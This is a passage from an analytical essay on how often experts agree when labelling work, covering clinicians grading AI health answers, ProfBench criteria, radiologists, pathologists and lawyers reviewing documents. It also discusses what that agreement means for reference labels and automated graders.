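The Rwandan doctors also used a scale, but the study's procedure removed their largest disagreements. The researchers chose 524 questions from community health workers and collected six answers to each, one from a local clinician and five from AI models. Two doctors independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, which included logical reasoning, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. They then met to discuss any scores that differed by more than one point. The researchers dropped the 18 questions on which scores still differed by more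 than one point after the discussion.

The procedure therefore ensures that every pair of scores in the final dataset is within one point. The removal of only 18 questions is weak evidence that the doctors agreed, because discussion had already closed some gaps and many scores were near the top of the scale. Gemini-2, the best model in English, averaged 4.56 out of 5, so at least three quarters of its scores were 4 or 5. Two doctors assigning such scores at random would rarely differ by more than a point.

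Bunched scores also make it harder to test an automated grader on such answers. In a similar study in Kenya, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, human raters gave nearly all answers high marks for avoiding demographic and socioeconomic bias, whether an AI model or a clinician had written them.

An automated judge that gave every answer top marks for avoiding bias would agree closely with those raters, even if it read none of the answers. Testing whether a judge can recognize bias requires including answers that experts have found to be biased.

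Automated graders have agreed closely with physicians on some tasks that are more structured. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a language model sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories as physicians. It matched the physicians' reference label on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply that about 53% agreement would be expected by chance. Four equally common categories would give 25%, so a few categories must have covered most of the answers.

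*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested automated judges on AI-written summaries of medical records. The best judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators' scores, meaning that roughly 82% of the variation in scores came from differences between the summaries rather than between the people or programs scoring them.

The same coefficient can be much lower on a broader range of tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a medical evaluation in which the coefficient was 0.43 between clinicians and 0.47 for a panel of language models. A panel of clinicians would probably also be more consistent than one clinician alone, so the language models' slightly higher coefficient does not show that a language model judges better than a clinician.

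### Do narrow criteria raise agreement?

Experts agree most in studies with very specific criteria. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each wrote tasks they might give a junior colleague, along with 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria for each task. One finance task is to write an investment memo about an organization that raises money for vaccines. One criterion is whether the memo states that breaching the organization's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

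The person who wrote the criteria also marked the AI answers against them, and those marks became the reference labels. To check these labels, two other experts in the same field marked 1,127 answer-criterion pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.912.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) reports nearly as high a value, a Cohen's kappa of 0.841, for research reports written by AI systems. Ten annotators with PhD-level training checked whether 12 reports contained specific pieces of required knowledge, which gave 3,695 combinations of report and criterion. The kappa was calculated before a third annotator settled the disagreements.

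Here are the studies in order, from the broadest question to the narrowest:

| Study | What the experts decided | Experts | Items | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | Three per piece of AI work | 208 tasks | 70.8%, kappa at most 0.42 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | How good an output is on ten qualities | 15 | 250 outputs | 30.8–53.4% exact, AC2 0.49–0.80 |
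| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer meets a general criterion | 186 | 29,511 cases | 77.5%, kappa about 0.36 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Whether a report contains required knowledge | 10 | 3,695 combinations | Kappa 0.841 |
| Wang and colleagues, ProfBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion written for the task | Two besides the author | 1,127 combinations | Kappa 0.912 |

The pattern fits the claim that narrow criteria raise agreement but doesn't prove it, because the studies also differ in their subjects, experts and answers. A direct test would have the same experts grade the same answers twice, once with broad questions and once with narrow criteria. The closest evidence so far is the experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which agreement rose by five to seven points when crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. That increase is far smaller than the difference between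 HealthBench and ProfBench.

HealthBench is the best evidence that written yes-or-no criteria don't ensure high agreement by themselves. Its physicians chose between "met" and "not met", much like the experts in ProfBench, yet their kappa was less than half as high. A likely reason is that the reanalyzed marks cover only 34 criteria, each reused across many conversations, so physicians had to decide what a criterion required in each one. The criteria in ProfBench usually name the required statement, so the expert only has to look for it. The clinicians' ten-part tool has the same weakness as HealthBench. It separates empathy from accuracy, but a clinician must still decide what counts as empathetic.

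Borgohain and Mariathas found that the wording of criteria in HealthBench had very little effect on disagreement among physicians. Criteria that called for a value judgment produced somewhat more disagreement, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. Differences between individual criteria explained between 3.6% and 6.9%. These results suggest that rewording a general criterion won't help much. They provide little evidence on whether replacing it with a list of specific facts would help, because none of the comparisons included such a list.

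High agreement between experts also makes it harder for an automated grader to match them. On ProfBench, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.4%. These scores are macro F1 minus a penalty for favoring the answers of particular AI models. The experts' kappa of 0.912 corresponds to a macro F1 of about 96%, so Gemini would have agreed with the reference labels as well as another expert only if its penalty were around 17 points, which is unlikely. GPT-4.1 scored lower on HealthBench (70.9%) than on ProfBench, but it did about as well as another expert only on HealthBench.

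### What narrow criteria leave out

Narrow criteria raise agreement partly because experts need less judgment to apply them. In *DRBench Pro*, annotators marked a criterion as satisfied if the report stated or clearly paraphrased the required knowledge, and they were told not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. Their agreement shows that they could reliably find a statement in a report, but a report could contain every required statement and also make false ones that no criterion mentions.

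Criteria may also omit qualities that matter to people who use the work. Only 3.0% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, which includes formatting and clarity. In GDPval, where professionals judged whole pieces of work, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A grader that checked only the facts would miss those errors.

ProfBench's automated judges see only the answer and one criterion, not the original request. The researchers designed the criteria to work without the request and thought including it might confuse the judge. This simplifies each decision, but the judge cannot detect when an answer ignores part of the request unless a criterion covers that part.

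Much of the disagreement may move to an earlier stage, when someone chooses the criteria. In ProfBench, one professional writes the criteria for a task and rates the importance of each, and reviewers then suggest changes. The reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. The kappa of 0.912 measures agreement on whether an answer meets the revised criteria. It does not measure whether a second professional would have chosen the same criteria or rated their importance the same way.

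One criterion for the vaccine memo, for example, requires it to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments in the world. Experts can easily agree on whether a memo says this, though they might well disagree on whether a good investment memo needs to. An automated grader trained on their marks would lower the score of every memo that left it out.

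## Radiologists reading the same images

A radiologist examines an image for signs of disease, describes anything unusual and recommends what to do next. Two radiologists may disagree about whether something is there, what it is or how worrying it is. Many of their judgments can later be checked against a biopsy or a diagnosis, unlike preference comparisons.

### Ten radiologists and 150 women

In *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (Elmore, Wells and colleagues, 1994), ten radiologists independently read breast X-rays from the same 150 women. Twenty-seven of the women had biopsy-confirmed cancer, and the other 123 showed no sign of it over three years of follow-up. The radiologists called each woman's images normal, probably benign, indeterminate or suspicious for cancer. The median agreement between two radiologists was 78%, with a weighted kappa of 0.47.

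The 78% includes partial credit for near misses. Two radiologists earned about two thirds of a point for choosing neighboring categories and one third for choosing categories two steps apart. Howard's 1994 thesis, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, uses the same readings and gives the full counts for one pair whose weighted agreement was also 78%. They chose the same category for 71 of the 150 women, or 47%. Their choices were one step apart for 60 women and two steps apart for 17. For the remaining two women, one radiologist chose "normal" and the other "suspicious for cancer".

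Median agreement on whether to recommend a biopsy was 85%, and kappa was 0.49. Individual radiologists recommended biopsies for between 9% and 31% of the women.

For 25% of the women, at least one of the ten radiologists recommended a biopsy while another recommended only routine follow-up. But only 3% of all pairwise comparisons showed this disagreement. Ten radiologists form 45 pairs, and on average about five of the 45 pairs disagreed this way about each of these women. The 25% would probably rise if more radiologists read the images, so the 3% is the better figure to compare with other studies.

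Matching labels can also hide a disagreement. For 9% of the women, two radiologists both recommended a biopsy but named different breasts. Such pairs count as matches in the 85% agreement on biopsies.

The sample was harder to read than a normal day's images. The researchers had deliberately included many abnormal images, and 18% of the women had cancer, whereas screening normally finds it in about 1%. Howard expected both agreement and kappa to be higher on ordinary screening images.

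### Why they disagreed

In *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, an editorial on the study, Kopans (1994) found it unsurprising that radiologists vary in skill, as people do in every occupation. The readings support this. Two of the ten radiologists each recommended immediate further tests for 96% of the women with cancer, but one also recommended them for 40% of the women without cancer and the other for 64%. Caution alone can't explain that gap, because a more cautious radiologist of equal skill would also have recommended them for more of the women with cancer.

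After the readings, eight of the ten radiologists met to discuss six cases that had divided them. In one case, the woman turned out not to have cancer. Three of the ten had called her images normal, one probably benign, four indeterminate and two suspicious.

One radiologist had noticed thickening around the left nipple and suspected Paget's disease, a cancer of the nipple. Another had missed the thickening and was "fairly shocked" to see it at the meeting. A third thought the difference between the two breasts was within the normal range. They also shared criteria for telling harmless specks of calcium from suspicious ones, but disagreed about whether the specks in these images met them.

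Howard concluded that a standard vocabulary would not be enough to solve the problem. Discussion can correct an oversight, as it did for the radiologist who had missed the thickening, but it is less likely to settle how much thickening should prompt further tests. That depends on how many healthy women a radiologist is willing to test to find one more cancer.

### Reading the same images again

Five months later, the ten radiologists read the same images a second time. For 50 of the women, they had exactly the same information on both occasions, so Howard used these to measure repeat agreement:

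| Judgment | Two radiologists | One radiologist, five months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (weighted) | 78%, kappa 0.47 | 84%, kappa 0.57 |
| Whether to recommend a biopsy | 85%, kappa 0.49 | 91%, kappa 0.71 |

Memory probably didn't inflate the radiologists' agreement with their own earlier readings by much. Seven did not realize they were seeing the same images again, and only one said they recognized more than 3% of them.

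Individual inconsistency could account for more than half of the disagreement between radiologists. Radiologists changed their own biopsy recommendation for 9% of women, while two radiologists differed on 15%. If all ten had applied the same standard and wavered only on close cases, two radiologists would have differed about as often as one radiologist differed from their own earlier reading. The estimate is crude because the two figures are medians from different numbers of women.

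The same connection appears in individual radiologists, since one whose own readings vary cannot match anyone else's very closely. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 CT scans twice, looking for abnormal changes in the lung tissue. The least consistent had a kappa of 0.48 between their own two readings and 0.36 to 0.52 with the other three radiologists. Those three had kappas of 0.69 to 0.83 between their own readings and 0.51 to 0.73 with each other.

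### Routine screening

Agreement looks much higher in routine screening. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers breast X-rays of 401,682 women at 22 English screening centers. Two readers independently decided whether each woman should return for further tests. They agreed on 93.6% of women at a first screening and 97.2% at later ones, when earlier images can help. Kappa was about 0.62 for both groups.

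Most of this agreement was about women whom neither reader wanted to recall. Across the two groups, at least one reader recalled 26,929 women, but both recalled only 12,667 of them, or 47%. When one reader recalled a woman, the other did too about 64% of the time.

Quinn and colleagues argue that kappa is unsuitable for screening because it depends too much on how common recalls are. They point out that percent agreement was lower for women with cancer (about 90%) than for women without it (94% at first screenings and 97% at later ones), while kappa was higher for women with cancer. Women counted as having cancer if they were diagnosed at that screening, at the next one or in between.

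But their counts suggest that kappa was also picking up something real. Among women with cancer whom at least one reader recalled, both readers recalled 83%. Among women without cancer, the figure was 41%. Readers therefore agreed much more about which cancers looked suspicious than about which healthy women did. (The 83% may be slightly too high, because recalling a woman makes a diagnosis more likely.)

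Percent agreement was lowest when both readers recalled many women, which fits this explanation. Quinn and colleagues infer that the extra women recalled by such readers differ from one reader to the other, and that most of these women do not have cancer.

### Deciding whether there is anything to label

In screening, both readers make a decision about every woman. When radiologists search a chest CT scan for nodules, which are small rounded spots in the lung, they must first decide where there is anything to label. Nobody can count the places where two radiologists agreed there was no nodule, so percent agreement and kappa can't be calculated in the usual way.

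*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* describes how a widely available set of CT scans got its labels. Four radiologists first marked each scan independently, sorting their findings into nodules of at least 3 mm, smaller nodules, and other lesions of at least 3 mm. Each then saw all four sets of marks and could revise their own, but they did not have to reach a consensus.

The consortium's finished collection contains 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more. All four radiologists gave that label to only 928 of them, or 35%.

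For the other 65%, a radiologist might have seen the lesion but measured it at just under 3 mm, or decided that it was a scar. The radiologists had all seen one another's marks before giving their final opinions, so much of the remaining disagreement was probably about what a lesion was or how large it was.

Agreement also varies with the kind of abnormality. In *Histological Patterns and Mammographic Presentation of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, two radiologists described 141 cases of a breast cancer that often spreads without forming a distinct lump. In 68% of cases, they agreed on whether there was a mass. In only 47%, they agreed on whether there was distorted tissue or increased density, which the study combined into one category. A likely reason is that a mass often has a visible edge, while distortion and density are matters of degree.

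The two radiologists gave the same complete description in only 23% of cases, although agreement on individual features ranged from 45% to 95%. Complete agreement is less common because every feature has to match. If two people agreed on each of five features 75% of the time, and agreement on each feature was independent of the others, they would agree on all five only 24% of the time.

The radiologists agreed in 89% of cases on whether there was more than one tumor, mainly because both usually saw only one. At least one of them saw several tumors in 25 cases, and both did in 9 of those.

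### Choosing the reference label

Anyone who tests a radiology program has to decide which label counts as correct. The cheapest option is to extract labels from reports that radiologists have already written. Testers can also take a majority vote, have a panel settle disagreements, or wait for a biopsy or follow-up.

Labels taken from radiology reports usually don't show where radiologists disagreed. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?*, research in Norwegian hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists requested a second reading for 39% of CT scans and 24% of X-rays, but fewer than 10% of departments recorded the discrepancies. A program trained on the final reports could not learn which findings the two radiologists disagreed on.

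Some researchers collect several new labels for each image instead. For *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density*, seven breast radiologists graded the density of 2,000 breasts, with three grading each one. This costs more, but it lets researchers measure disagreement before combining the labels.

The rule for combining labels can change a program's score even when its output stays the same. Suppose a program marks exactly the 928 lung nodules that all four radiologists marked. It finds 100% of the nodules if the reference requires all four marks, but 35% if one mark is enough. A program that marks all 2,669 nodules marked by at least one radiologist would find every nodule under either rule, but 65% of its marks would count as false alarms under the stricter one.

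The English screening data show how much the reference can vary in practice. These totals come from adding Quinn and colleagues' counts for first and later screenings:

| Women who count as positive | Number | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled by both readers | 12,667 | 3.2% |
| Recalled in the final decision | 15,979 | 4.0% |
| Recalled by the first reader | 20,563 | 5.1% |
| Recalled by at least one reader | 26,929 | 6.7% |
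| Diagnosed with cancer by the next screening | 6,856 | 1.7% |

If a program made exactly the same decisions as the second reader and was graded against the first, it would catch 62% of the women it should have recalled, and 67% of its recalls would count as correct. Graded against cancer diagnoses, it would catch 54% of the women diagnosed with cancer, and only 19% of its recalls would count as correct.

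The 19% does not mean the second reader did badly. A recall is a decision to investigate, so it can be reasonable even if the woman turns out to be healthy. Diagnoses are also an imperfect reference for what a reader should have seen. More than a third of the cancers in these data were found only at the next screening, and some may not have been visible earlier. Elmore and colleagues' study has the same problem to a lesser degree, since 5 of its 27 women with cancer were diagnosed more than a year after the X-ray.

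The method used to settle disagreements can push the final label in one direction. When the English readers disagreed, a further decision, called arbitration, determined whether to recall the woman. Arbitration led to a recall in only about 23% of the 14,262 disputed cases, assuming that every woman recalled by both readers returned for tests. A program tested against the final decisions would lose points for many recalls that one of the two readers had also made.

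Doctors diagnosed cancer by the next screening in 26% of the women both readers had recalled, 5% of those only one had recalled, and 0.8% of those neither had recalled. Women only one reader had recalled were thus about six times as likely to receive a cancer diagnosis as women neither had recalled. Keeping both readers' decisions preserves this difference, which is lost if both groups are given the reference label "no recall".

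## Pathologists reading the same slides

A pathologist diagnoses disease by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. When a radiologist finds something suspicious, a biopsy usually shows whether it is cancer, so a pathologist's diagnosis often becomes the reference label for other doctors and for AI programs. But that diagnosis is also one person's reading, and a second pathologist may read the same slide differently.

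### Breast biopsies

Joann Elmore, who led the 1994 mammogram study, later ran two large studies of pathologists. In the first, *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues randomly drew 240 biopsies from 19,498 cases in New Hampshire and Vermont, deliberately oversampling difficult ones. The biopsies fell into four categories. The mildest is benign tissue without atypia, followed by atypia, an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells that raises a woman's risk of later cancer. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancerous-looking cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and invasive cancer has spread into the surrounding tissue.

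Three internationally recognized breast pathologists first diagnosed all 240 biopsies alone. All three agreed on 180, or 75%, and they settled the other 60 by discussion. Even if two of the three had agreed in every disputed case, a randomly chosen pair would have agreed on only 83% of biopsies.

The discussion sometimes overturned the majority view. In one biopsy, two of the experts missed a tiny area of invasive cancer and diagnosed DCIS, but the panel agreed at a meeting that the cancer was there. A majority vote would have produced a label that the panel itself considered wrong. Judging by the published counts, in 5 to 10 of the 60 disputed cases the panel settled on a diagnosis that at most one member had originally given.

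The researchers then recruited 115 practicing pathologists from eight states. Each read 60 of the slides, one per biopsy, without any shared definitions of the categories. They couldn't order extra tests or ask a colleague, as they could at work. They agreed with the panel on 75.3% of 6,900 readings:

| Panel's diagnosis | Share of slides | Panel members before discussion, same diagnosis | Pathologists, same diagnosis | Pathologists, less severe | Pathologists, more severe |
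|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 30% | 91% | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 30% | 80% | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 30% | 97% | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 10% | 97% | 96% | 4% | – |

The pathologists almost always recognized invasive cancer, but they agreed with the panel on fewer than half of the atypia readings. Of the 27 pathologists who read one atypia slide, 13 diagnosed atypia, 9 called it benign and 5 called it DCIS. A woman whose pathologist calls atypia benign may miss closer monitoring, and one whose pathologist calls it DCIS may have surgery or radiation she doesn't need.

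The overall agreement rate of 75.3% depends on how many slides of each kind the researchers chose. Atypia made up 30% of the test but only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. Overall agreement would probably be higher in ordinary practice, even if the pathologists were no better at recognizing atypia.

The panel members' 80% on atypia is also somewhat flattering, because each member helped to set the reference label.

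Pathologists also often disagree with their own earlier diagnoses of atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies again months later. They repeated a diagnosis of invasive cancer 92% of the time, DCIS 84% and atypia 53%. The figure for atypia is close to the 48% agreement with the panel, which suggests that much of the disagreement about atypia comes from slides that the same pathologist might diagnose differently on a second reading.

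The pathologists could partly tell which slides were doubtful. They wanted a second opinion on 36% of readings, and they agreed with the panel on 63% of those, compared with 82% of the rest. But nearly half of all disagreements with the panel came from readings for which they saw no need for a second opinion. A system that sent readings for human review only when the labeler felt unsure would miss those disagreements.

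### Moles and melanomas

*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), the second study, found much lower agreement on skin biopsies ranging from ordinary moles to melanoma. The researchers again used 240 biopsies and a panel of three experts. Each of 187 pathologists from ten states read 48 slides.

The pathologists used an average of ten different terms for each biopsy, and 36 of them used 18 different terms for a single slide. Many of these terms lead to the same treatment, so the researchers sorted them into five classes by treatment, ranging from no further treatment (class I) to wide surgery and possibly more (class V).

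At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without knowing it. The table shows how often a pathologist's class matched the panel's, another pathologist's and their own earlier one:

| Class | Example | With the panel | With another pathologist | With own earlier reading | Share of study slides | Share in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 71% | 77% | 10% | 83.1% |
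| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 25% | 35% | 15% | 8.3% |
| III | Melanoma in situ | 40% | 45% | 60% | 25% | 4.5% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 46% | 63% | 24% | 2.2% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 77% | 83% | 25% | 1.9% |
| All | | 52% | 55% | 67% | | |

(The panel's diagnosis sets the class in the "with the panel" column. In the next two columns, it is the first pathologist's own reading.)

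Kappa was 0.42 between two pathologists and 0.57 between two readings by the same pathologist. A pathologist who diagnosed a class II lesion gave the same class on a second reading only about a third of the time.

The pathologists agreed with each other slightly more often than with the panel, because when they disagreed with the panel, their diagnosis was milder 87% of the time. They put 2,618 of the 8,976 readings in class I, while 935 would have been there according to the panel's diagnoses.

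An automated grader trained on these pathologists' labels would learn the same leaning. Collecting more labels from similar pathologists would cancel out some individual mistakes but not a tendency they share. We can't tell from the study whether the panel or the pathologists were closer to the truth, because no biological test can settle these diagnoses.

Elmore and colleagues also estimated how often the panel would confirm a pathologist's diagnosis in everyday practice. When they weighted each class by how common it is at a large health plan in the Pacific Northwest, overall agreement rose from 52% to 82.8%. It rose only because the weighting counts ordinary moles, on which agreement is high, much more heavily.

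With the same weights, a program that called every biopsy class I without looking at it would match the panel 83.1% of the time, slightly more than the 82.8% for pathologists, and would miss every melanoma. The 82.8% is therefore almost no guide to accuracy on the difficult diagnoses. When a pathologist in everyday practice chooses class II, III or IV, the panel would confirm the choice only 26%, 35% or 51% of the time, respectively.

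These classes cover about 15% of biopsies. Pathologists would most want an automated second opinion on them, but the labels for training and testing a program are least dependable here. Testers who report a separate result for each class can at least show whether a program's high score comes from the easy slides.

### Prostate grades

Pathologists disagree more about how serious a prostate tumor is than about whether there is one. In the Gleason system, they grade the main tissue patterns by how abnormal they look and add two grades together, so a tumor with grades 3 and 4 scores 7. Newer guidelines sort these scores into five grade groups.

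For *Interobserver reproducibility of Gleason grading of prostatic carcinoma* (2001), ten specialists in urologic pathology scored 46 biopsies that contained cancer. When the researchers sorted the scores into four ranges, each specialist's kappa with the others was between 0.47 and 0.64. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 on the full scores. At least seven of the ten specialists agreed on the range for 38 biopsies. The other eight included tumors on the border between two patterns.

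In a companion paper, Lane, Johnson and colleagues (2001) gave those 38 biopsies to 41 general pathologists in Georgia. Their kappa was 0.435, lower than any of the specialists' values, even though the test no longer included the biopsies that had divided the specialists. The difference between the two groups could well be larger on a full set of biopsies. Kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.88. The general pathologists tended to grade too low, and did so 47% of the time for tumors that the specialists had scored 7.

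In a later study, *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, six specialists reviewed prostate biopsies from the same group of men. Their kappa was 0.90 on whether a biopsy contained cancer. It fell to 0.67 when they also had to separate grade group 1, the mildest cancers, from groups 2 to 5. Since the pathologists and slides were the same, the drop mainly reflects the finer distinction.

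### Training on one set of pathologists and testing on another

Many AI programs learn from whatever labels are available in large numbers and are then tested against a smaller set of better ones. In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) describe PANDA, a 2020 competition that worked this way. They released 10,616 digitized biopsies, which 1,290 developers used to build grading programs. The labels for the Dutch biopsies came from routine hospital reports, and a single specialist labeled the Swedish ones.

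Several teams considered these labels unreliable and cleaned them automatically. When a pathologist's grade was far from their model's prediction, they dropped the biopsy or changed its label. This can remove mistakes, but it can also remove difficult cases that the pathologist got right and the model got wrong, so testing against new labels is essential.

The researchers chose 15 programs and tested them on biopsies that the developers had never seen:

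| Test biopsies | Who set the reference grades | Programs' average weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same Dutch and Swedish centers as the training data | Panels of three and four specialists | 0.931 |
| United States | Two specialists per biopsy, and a third if they disagreed | 0.862 |
| Another Swedish set | One specialist | 0.868 |

The specialist who graded the other Swedish set had also labeled the Swedish training data. This makes the American biopsies a stricter test, because the 0.868 may partly measure how well the programs had learned his grading habits. Bulten and colleagues did find, however, that he agreed closely with other specialists.

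Two panel members had an average weighted kappa of 0.907 with each other on the American biopsies and 0.926 on some of those from the original centers. So on biopsies from the original centers, the programs agreed with the panels about as well as two specialists agreed with each other, but on the American biopsies they agreed less well. Bulten and colleagues suspect that differences between the biopsies themselves caused the drop. Differences in grading standards probably didn't, because when European specialists graded American biopsies and vice versa, each group's majority vote agreed almost perfectly with the other's reference grades.

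They also compared the programs with general pathologists. On 70 Dutch biopsies, the programs' weighted kappa with the specialists was 0.876, compared with 0.765 for 13 pathologists from eight countries. The programs had an advantage because they had trained on biopsies from the same hospital. On 237 American biopsies, the kappa was 0.828 for the programs and 0.820 for 20 American pathologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

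Yet the programs and the American pathologists made nearly opposite mistakes. A typical program wrongly diagnosed cancer in 25% of the benign biopsies, while a typical pathologist did so in 5%. The pathologists missed 7.3% of the cancers on average, compared with 1.9% for the programs.

Weighted kappa hides this difference because it treats most of the false alarms as small errors. On a six-level scale from benign to grade group 5, mistaking benign tissue for grade group 1 is an error of one level. With squared penalties, this error counts a twenty-fifth as much as mistaking benign tissue for grade group 5, even though it gives the patient a cancer diagnosis.

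The choice of measure also makes PANDA's results look much better than a later hospital study's. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* reports agreement on grade groups between a program and the pathologists who used it, with kappas of 0.5 at one site and 0.4 at another. These kappas appear to give no credit for near misses, so they can't be compared with PANDA's 0.86. The study describes them as similar to what might be expected between two pathologists, but its own pathologists had agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.63 in a grading exercise.

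### Eight experts and a tie-breaker

Reference labels from a large expert panel can still depend heavily on one person. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) built a set of labeled skin images for developing and testing AI programs. Eight experts independently reviewed 792 suspicious spots from eight German hospitals and classified each as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, a mole or something else.

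All eight experts agreed on 53.5% of cases. Unanimity is a demanding standard, since a single dissenter breaks it. Fleiss' kappa was 0.701, which means two of the experts picked at random would agree on about 80% of cases.

Kappa was 0.742 for moles and 0.725 for invasive melanoma, but only 0.428 for non-invasive melanoma. Of the 73 cases labeled non-invasive melanoma, the eight experts were unanimous on 10, and 28 had only the five votes needed for a majority. The panel failed to reach a majority on 34 of the 103 thinnest invasive melanomas, compared with 3 of the 96 thicker ones.

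When no diagnosis had at least five votes, the most experienced panel member decided. This happened in 72 cases, and he labeled 37 of them invasive melanoma and 6 non-invasive melanoma. Across all the slides, he had diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and non-invasive melanoma less often, than any other member, so a different tie-breaker would probably have labeled fewer cases invasive melanoma. Programs tested on these cases would lose points for disagreeing with him, even where most of the panel had disagreed with him too.

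The final labels differed from the local hospital's diagnosis in 14.9% of cases. In 11 of these, all eight experts agreed on a diagnosis that the local pathologist had not made. Those local diagnoses weren't necessarily mistakes, because at least one hospital routinely used special stains that the panel didn't have.

### What patients' outcomes add

A program that agrees with a panel has learned to sort slides the way those experts do. This is useful because doctors choose treatments based on the category, but it doesn't show that the categories predict patients' outcomes. In the breast study, Elmore and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict outcomes better than the other pathologists' do.

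One patient's outcome rarely shows which pathologist read a slide correctly. A woman with atypia may never develop cancer, and once a surgeon removes a suspicious mole, nobody can find out what it would have become. So researchers have to follow many patients and check whether those with more serious diagnoses do worse.

*Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4* reports such a check for men who had their prostates removed. The pathologists agreed only moderately on grade groups, with an alpha of 0.626. But whichever pathologist did the grading, men with higher grades were more likely to have signs of the cancer returning. Labels can therefore carry information about a disease even when pathologists often disagree about individual patients. PANDA has no equivalent evidence, because Bulten and colleagues did not compare the programs' grades with patients'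 outcomes.

*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* evaluates a program that scores biopsies of MASH, a liver disease caused by a build-up of fat. The paper reports kappas of 0.62 to 0.74 between the program and an expert consensus. The program matched the consensus on 82% of the standard disease scores, and the average pathologist matched it on 81%.

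The program also gave the same score every time it read the same slide, so its kappa with its own earlier readings was 1. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review that describes a later trial of the program, pathologists who score liver fat have a kappa of 0.72 with their own earlier readings and 0.63 with other experts. The program's consistency is useful in a drug trial, where inconsistent scores can hide a drug's effect, but it isn't evidence that the scores are accurate.

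The stronger evidence comes from following the patients. Among people with advanced scarring of the liver, the program's scores predicted how long they would live without the disease getting worse. But these were finer, continuous scores, not the standard grades on which the program had matched the pathologists.

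## Lawyers reviewing the same documents

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, such as every email that discusses a certain kind of transaction. The lawyers for the side receiving the request go through its files and decide whether each one is relevant. The court may penalize their client if they miss too many relevant documents, but if they mark too many as relevant, the client pays for extra work and hands over more than it had to.

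No independent test can show whether a document was relevant, so the closest thing to a correct answer is the judgment of the senior lawyer in charge, who certifies to the court that the search was adequate.

### One case, reviewed again

When the phone company Verizon acquired its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice requested documents about the deal. Verizon had 225 lawyers review 1.6 million documents, which took four months and cost $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams, each with five experienced reviewers, read the same random sample of 5,000 of those documents without knowing the original decisions (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010, *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*).

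The two teams agreed with each other on 70.3% of the documents. But Team A marked 1,209 documents as relevant and Team B marked 1,438, and only 580 documents were on both lists. At least one team marked 2,067, which gives

overlap = marked by both / marked by at least one = 580 / 2,067 = 28%

The two figures differ so much because neither team marked 2,933 of the documents. Those documents count as agreement but have no effect on overlap. If the sample had included another 5,000 junk emails that both teams rejected, agreement would have risen to 85%, but overlap would have stayed at 28%. The English mammogram readers showed the same pattern.

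Overlap needs a baseline too. Two teams that marked 1,209 and 1,438 documents at random would overlap on about 15%.

Here are the study's main comparisons. The overlaps, and all the kappas except the first, come from its published counts.

| Who is compared | Share marked relevant | Agreement | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A with Team B | 24% and 29% | 70.3% | 28% | 0.24 |
| Original lawyers with Team A | 10% and 24% | 75.6% | 16% | 0.16 |
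| Original lawyers with Team B | 10% and 29% | 72.0% | 16% | 0.15 |
| Original lawyers with program C | 9% and 16% | 83.2% | 21% | 0.25 |
| Original lawyers with program D | 9% and 17% | 83.6% | 23% | 0.29 |

Team A agreed with the original lawyers more often than with Team B, but its overlap with the original lawyers was smaller. The original lawyers marked so few documents as relevant that most of the agreement was on irrelevant ones. A program that marked no documents as relevant would have agreed with them on 90% of the sample, more than any team or program in the table.

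Roitblat and colleagues consider these agreement rates similar to those from TREC, a series of search-technology tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. In one TREC check, two people agreed on about 76% of documents. But the first person had marked half of those documents relevant, so 76% corresponds to a kappa of 0.52, while Team A's 75.6% agreement with the original lawyers corresponds to a kappa of 0.16.

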